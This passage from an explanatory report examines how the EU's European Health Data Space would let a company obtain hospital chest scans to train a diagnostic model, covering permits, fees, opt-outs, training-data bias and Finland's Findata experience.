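The duty covers public and private organisations that provide care, carry out health research or develop health products, from hospitals and nursing homes to makers of wellness apps. They must supply patient records, registry data, insurance claims and many other kinds of data, but only what they already hold in electronic form. The EHDS creates no new datasets, as Misek, Bencze and colleagues (2026) point out in *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out*. They wrote it for TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project that helps countries prepare for the EHDS.

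| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | Deadline for countries to name their access bodies and for the European Commission to set the technical rules |
| 26 March 2029 | Holders must supply most kinds of data, and patients can opt out |
| 26 March 2031 | The duty extends to genetic and other molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts, and social, environmental and behavioural factors |
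| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can connect to the cross-border system |

The 2029 date applies to chest scans in patient records. But record systems do not have to export scans in a common European format until 2031, so early users may have to convert files from different hospitals.

The later date for social factors is unfortunate because, for two years, the company will be able to demand scans but not the separate data on patients' income or education that would help show whether poorer patients are missing.

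### How would a company get the scans?

The company would first search a public catalogue of datasets, then apply for a permit from a health data access body, the national authority that grants them. If it wants scans from several countries, it can file a single application. The PHG Foundation's *The European Health Data Space and the UK* describes the cross-border system, HealthData@EU, as one searchable catalogue with a common application portal. Each country's access body still makes its own decision, so the company could be approved in Spain but refused in Germany.

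The application must state who will use the data, for what purpose and for how long. It must also describe the expected benefit, the safeguards and the computing power the project needs. If anonymous data is enough, the company gets only that. Otherwise, it has to explain why it needs pseudonymised records, and the access body or a trusted third party keeps the key needed to reverse the pseudonymisation.

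The European Union's regulation allows health data to be used to train, test and evaluate algorithms as part of scientific research that serves public health or the quality and safety of care. It interprets research broadly, and its introduction includes privately funded work and the further development of existing products. A company that wants new scans to keep its model accurate on newer scanners would therefore have a better case than under the EDPB's draft guidelines on research. The regulation bans some uses, including advertising and setting insurance premiums.

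The company still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, probably legitimate interests. The EHDS rules provide the safeguards required by Article 9's research exception, so the company no longer has to find a suitable national research law.

#### Waiting times and fees

The access body has three months to decide on a complete application. The hospitals then have three months to deliver the scans, and the body normally has another two to make them available, for a total of eight months. The body can extend its own deadline for the decision and the hospitals' deadline by three months each, which would bring the total to 14 months.

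Fees must be proportionate to the cost of providing the data, and can include hospitals' costs of preparing it. Countries may offer discounts to groups such as university researchers and very small companies. Access bodies may also process applications from public institutions before those from companies, so a start-up could pay more and wait longer than a university.

A hospital that deliberately withholds data or misses the deadline risks a penalty for each day of delay. It can also be fined up to €10 million or, for a business, 2% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. But countries can decide whether such fines apply to public bodies, so public hospitals may face weaker penalties.

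#### Can the trained model leave?

The company would train its model in a secure processing environment, and the access body would check every download to make sure it contains no personal data. TEHDAS2's *Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment* (2025) treats the export of results as the end of the user's work there. The download rule does not mention trained models. The company could presumably export its model if the model counts as anonymous, which would require a case-by-case assessment like the one the EDPB described in 2024.

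Legislators evidently expected developers to take some models out of the secure environments, because access bodies must report how many AI applications developers have built with the data. But if each country's body judges models differently, a company might be able to export its model from one country's environment and not from another's.

A permit can last up to ten years and can be extended once, by up to ten more. The access body deletes the data from the environment within six months of the permit's expiry, but the company can ask it to keep the instructions for recreating the dataset. Someone who later finds a flaw in the model could then rebuild most of the training set, though they would need a new permit and patients who had since opted out would be missing. Rebuilding is difficult under a private contract with a deletion clause.

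### How ready are the countries?

As of December 2026, countries have less than four months left to name their access bodies. Spain is among the better prepared. Its health data portal opened in February 2026 and lists more than 330 datasets, according to the Spanish government's open data site, datos.gob.es (2026).

EFNA, a federation of neurological patients' groups, warns in *The European Health Data Space* that some countries are significantly behind and that national funding remains a problem. According to EP PerMed's *TEHDAS2 Guidelines to Support the Practical Implementation*, TEHDAS2 has published ten guidelines on subjects such as fees, access procedures and opt-outs. The guidelines are not binding, and governments still have to make many of the decisions. TEHDAS2 has urged them to settle early who is responsible for what, how opt-outs will work and who will anonymise the data.

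Cross-border training also needs more technical work. Participants at a May 2026 workshop called for shared secure environments and better tools for federated analysis (TEHDAS2, 2026). The Commission may provide an environment that holds data from several countries, but only if at least two national contact points ask for it. Without a shared environment, a company with permits in five countries may have to train its model separately in each.

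### What would change for the training set?

#### More hospitals

The biggest change is that a developer no longer has to persuade each hospital separately. In the earlier example, separate negotiations made scans from 20 district hospitals 20 times as expensive as the same number from one teaching hospital. With the EHDS, one application can name all 20, and a cautious data protection officer can no longer simply refuse. The developer would still pay for each hospital to prepare its files, but not for 20 contract negotiations.

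The EHDS makes a broad dataset cheaper but does not oblige anyone to request one. A company can still request everything from one teaching hospital to keep down its fees and the number of data formats it has to handle. Pressure to include a wider range of hospitals has to come from elsewhere, such as the AI Act's requirement for sufficiently representative data or customers who ask where the scans came from.

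Private agreements also remain legal. A company that already has a contract with a large hospital may prefer it to waiting eight to 14 months for access through the EHDS. National consent rules still apply to projects under these agreements, so the EHDS would not help the patients those rules leave out.

#### More patients from each hospital

Under the EHDS, patients' data are available for secondary use unless the patients opt out. Countries can no longer require consent for such use, though they may keep stricter safeguards for a few types of data. Neither Ireland's explicit-consent rule nor Germany's limits on passing research data to third parties should therefore prevent a hospital from supplying chest scans under a permit.

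An opt-out system could greatly increase the number of patients in the training data. Geneva's postal form brought in 23% of patients, whereas if 5% opted out, 95% would remain. The missing patients would also differ less between countries, making it easier to compare a model's accuracy across borders.

#### Better descriptions of the data

Datasets collected with public funding must have a quality label. Where applicable, it covers the completeness of the data, any checks for bias, and how well the sample represents the population. The label could help a developer notice, before applying for access, that a hospital's scans include few people over 80.

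The data holder fills in the label itself, although the access body can revoke it if it is wrong. The European Union's regulation sets no minimum level of representativeness. The Commission is due to define the label's technical details by March 2027, and those details will determine whether the label contains useful figures by age and area or only a vague sentence about coverage.

### Which gaps would remain?

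Countries can keep stricter safeguards for genetic and other molecular data, and for data from biobanks and wellness apps. They could probably continue to require consent for the use of genomes, so the training data for a genetic model might cover nearly all eligible patients in one country but only those who consented in another.

Data holders that are microenterprises are exempt. EU rules define a microenterprise as one with fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. Many GP practices and private specialists qualify. The exemption hardly affects chest scans, which mostly come from hospitals. It would matter far more for a model that predicts diabetes from routine GP visits, because patients who have never been in hospital could be missing from its training data.

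Governments can remove this exemption. They can also appoint an intermediary to supply data on behalf of some kinds of data holder, which could spare small practices from extracting the files themselves. Developers working across borders will need to check what each country has chosen, because a model trained on GP records could include data from small practices in one country but not in another.

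The EHDS also cannot supply data that does not exist in electronic form. Some countries have much better digital systems than others, and a hospital that keeps paper notes has nothing to share. French hospital records would still have no ethnicity field for bias tests, and people who never see a doctor would still be missing from every country's data.

De-identification also remains a problem for small groups. Access bodies must provide anonymous data whenever these are sufficient for the project, but an anonymous file may leave out the patients with rare diseases whom a nationwide request was supposed to add. Asking for pseudonymised records will often be worth the extra justification.

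### The right to opt out

Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can opt back in later. Once a patient has opted out, access bodies must keep their identifiable data out of projects approved afterwards, but projects with an earlier permit can continue to use it. A hospital does not have to collect extra identifying details just to find an opted-out patient in a dataset that no longer identifies anyone.

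Misek and colleagues describe limits to the opt-out that patients may not expect. An opt-out in one country has no effect in another, so a German who has also been treated in France has to opt out in both. An opt-out also does not cover uses outside the EHDS, such as a cancer registry that operates under national law. If parents opt out for a child, the choice normally stays in force when the child grows up, so some adults could be missing from the data because of their parents' decision.

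Countries may also allow partial opt-outs, such as for one type of data or one purpose. This could keep more people in the data, since someone who worries only about their psychiatric records would not have to withdraw everything. But a developer might then see a patient with no record of depression and assume they had never had it. To avoid this, the access body would need to mark the information as withheld, and the mark itself could reveal something sensitive.

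#### When does a 5% opt-out matter?

Suppose a country has a million patients, of whom 40,000 (4%) belong to group B, and 5% of all patients opt out. One person in 1,000 has the disease a model is meant to detect, so group B has 40 cases before anyone opts out. In the table, patients with the disease are assumed to be as likely to opt out as others in their group.

| Opt-out rate in group B | Opt-out rate among everyone else | Group B's share of the data | Cases left in group B |
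|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4.0% | 38 |
| 20% | 4.4% | 3.4% | 32 |
| 60% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 16 |

In all three rows, 950,000 patients remain, so the overall opt-out rate does not show how many cases group B loses. If everyone opts out at the same rate, the dataset loses two cases from the group. In the last row it loses 24, which may leave a developer too few to train on or to test the model reliably.

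In the second row, everyone else is about 1.2 times as likely as group B to be in the data. That is a smaller imbalance than Geneva's opt-in produced between Swiss and foreign patients, so the second row is less serious than it looks. The third row would require a much stronger reaction than occurred in any area of England by June 2021. But group B could also be people with a stigmatised diagnosis, such as HIV, and a leak of their records might make many of them withdraw.

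Access bodies could detect this early by publishing opt-out rates by age, area and, where the records allow it, diagnosis. Misek and colleagues suggest also asking people why they opted out, provided answering is voluntary. The Commission must evaluate the opt-out, including its effect on research, by March 2033. By then developers will have been training models on the data for up to four years.

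#### Exceptions to the opt-out

A country can pass a law that gives some users access to the data of patients who have opted out. The user must be a public body with public health tasks, or another organisation that carries out such tasks or works for a public authority. It must need the data for public health, policymaking, official statistics or research of important public interest, which could include work on rare diseases. It must also show that it cannot get the data in time by other means.

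The chest-scan company could not use this exception for its own product, however rare the disease. A public health authority might be able to use it to check how opted-out patients differ from the rest, or whether an approved model works equally well for them. Developers could then correct for at least some of the bias without seeing those patients' records. But using people's data after they have refused could damage trust and lead more people to opt out, so a government would need a good reason to allow it.

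### What can Finland's experience show?

Finland already has something close to an access body in Findata, its national permit authority. Findata received 316 applications in 2024 and made 340 decisions, according to Quantify Research, a consultancy that uses Findata's permits in its own work. The median decision took 82 days and the fastest took ten. Findata must decide within three months of receiving all the information it needs, according to Suomi.fi, the Finnish government's services website. The EHDS sets the same basic limit.

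These times are reasonable, but they may make the system look faster than it is. Only 114 of the 340 decisions granted new permits, while 183 changed existing ones. Changes are probably easier to assess, so a new project may typically wait longer than 82 days. The figure also leaves out the time spent collecting and preparing the data after the decision.

Larger countries will need much bigger access bodies than Finland's. Germany has about 15 times as many people, so if its researchers applied at the same rate per person, its access bodies would receive more than 4,700 applications a year, many from first-time applicants.

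Cost has been a persistent complaint in Finland. Dittmar & Indrenius, a Finnish law firm, notes criticism that the fees are high and too numerous, and that invoicing is complicated. Researchers may have to pay for the permit, for preparing the data and for using the secure environment. Most Finnish doctors in the earlier survey also said their costs had risen.

Finland has started to loosen its rules. Dittmar & Indrenius describe a planned reform under which fees would have to be transparent and Findata could let researchers process data in another environment, including one at a trusted university abroad. A 2026 amendment removed clinical research from the act on secondary use, so a clinical study no longer needs a permit under the act to use patient registry data, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *Act on the secondary use of health and social data*. A company that only wants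 to train a model on old scans would probably not benefit from that amendment.

Findata is good evidence that a country can run such a system without asking every patient for consent. It is weaker evidence for countries with poorer digital records, because Finland's registers were already unusually complete and easy to link through a personal identity code. If Finnish researchers find the process slow and expensive, it will probably be slower and more expensive at first in a country that is starting from scratch.

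### Objections from doctors and patients

Doctors' objections concern confidentiality and workload. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei, revised in 2016, calls for properly informed consent when a health database will serve many future purposes. Patients who say nothing about the EHDS have not given such consent. A national ethics rule requiring consent cannot block a permit, because the EU regulation takes precedence. A doctor who promised to keep a conversation private may therefore have to hand over the notes to an authority for a project that neither doctor nor patient has heard of.

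Supporters of the EHDS can reply that data users never receive patients' names. Users work in a secure environment, and anyone who tries to identify a patient faces a fine of up to €20 million or, for a business, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. Many private contracts provide weaker protection, particularly those that let researchers download the files. These safeguards address the concern about leaks better than the concern about consent, since a person can object to a use of their data however secure it is.

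The exemption for microenterprises largely resolves the objection about workload, but it leaves out their patients. Intermediaries are a better solution if governments pay for them, because small practices could then contribute data without doing most of the work.

Patients' groups have focused more on how the system will operate. The European Patients' Forum's *European Health Data Space implementation* (2026) raises concerns about how access bodies will issue permits and proposes solutions. Access bodies must cooperate with patients' organisations, but those organisations have no vote on applications. The regulation's introduction says that research should lead to products at affordable and fair prices, but price is not a permit criterion. A company could therefore train a model on a whole country's scans and then charge more for it than that country's hospitals can afford.

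Quinn (2026), in *Why Health Data Access Bodies risk becoming Europe’s weakest link*, is concerned about the access bodies, which will judge applications, prepare the data, provide secure environments and check what leaves them. The rules require enough staff and money, as well as safeguards against conflicts of interest between these tasks. However, the requirement does not guarantee that the bodies will have enough staff, and an overworked body could approve a harmful project or delay a useful one for months.

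Patients also need to know that they can opt out. The EHDS does not require anyone to notify each patient individually, so many will depend on public notices and campaigns. Misek and colleagues want access bodies to explain that widespread opt-outs can make data less representative, without presenting an opt-out as undesirable. Doing both is difficult. If public notices play down the right to refuse, patients may feel deceived when they learn of it from a newspaper, and England's experience suggests that many would then opt out at once.
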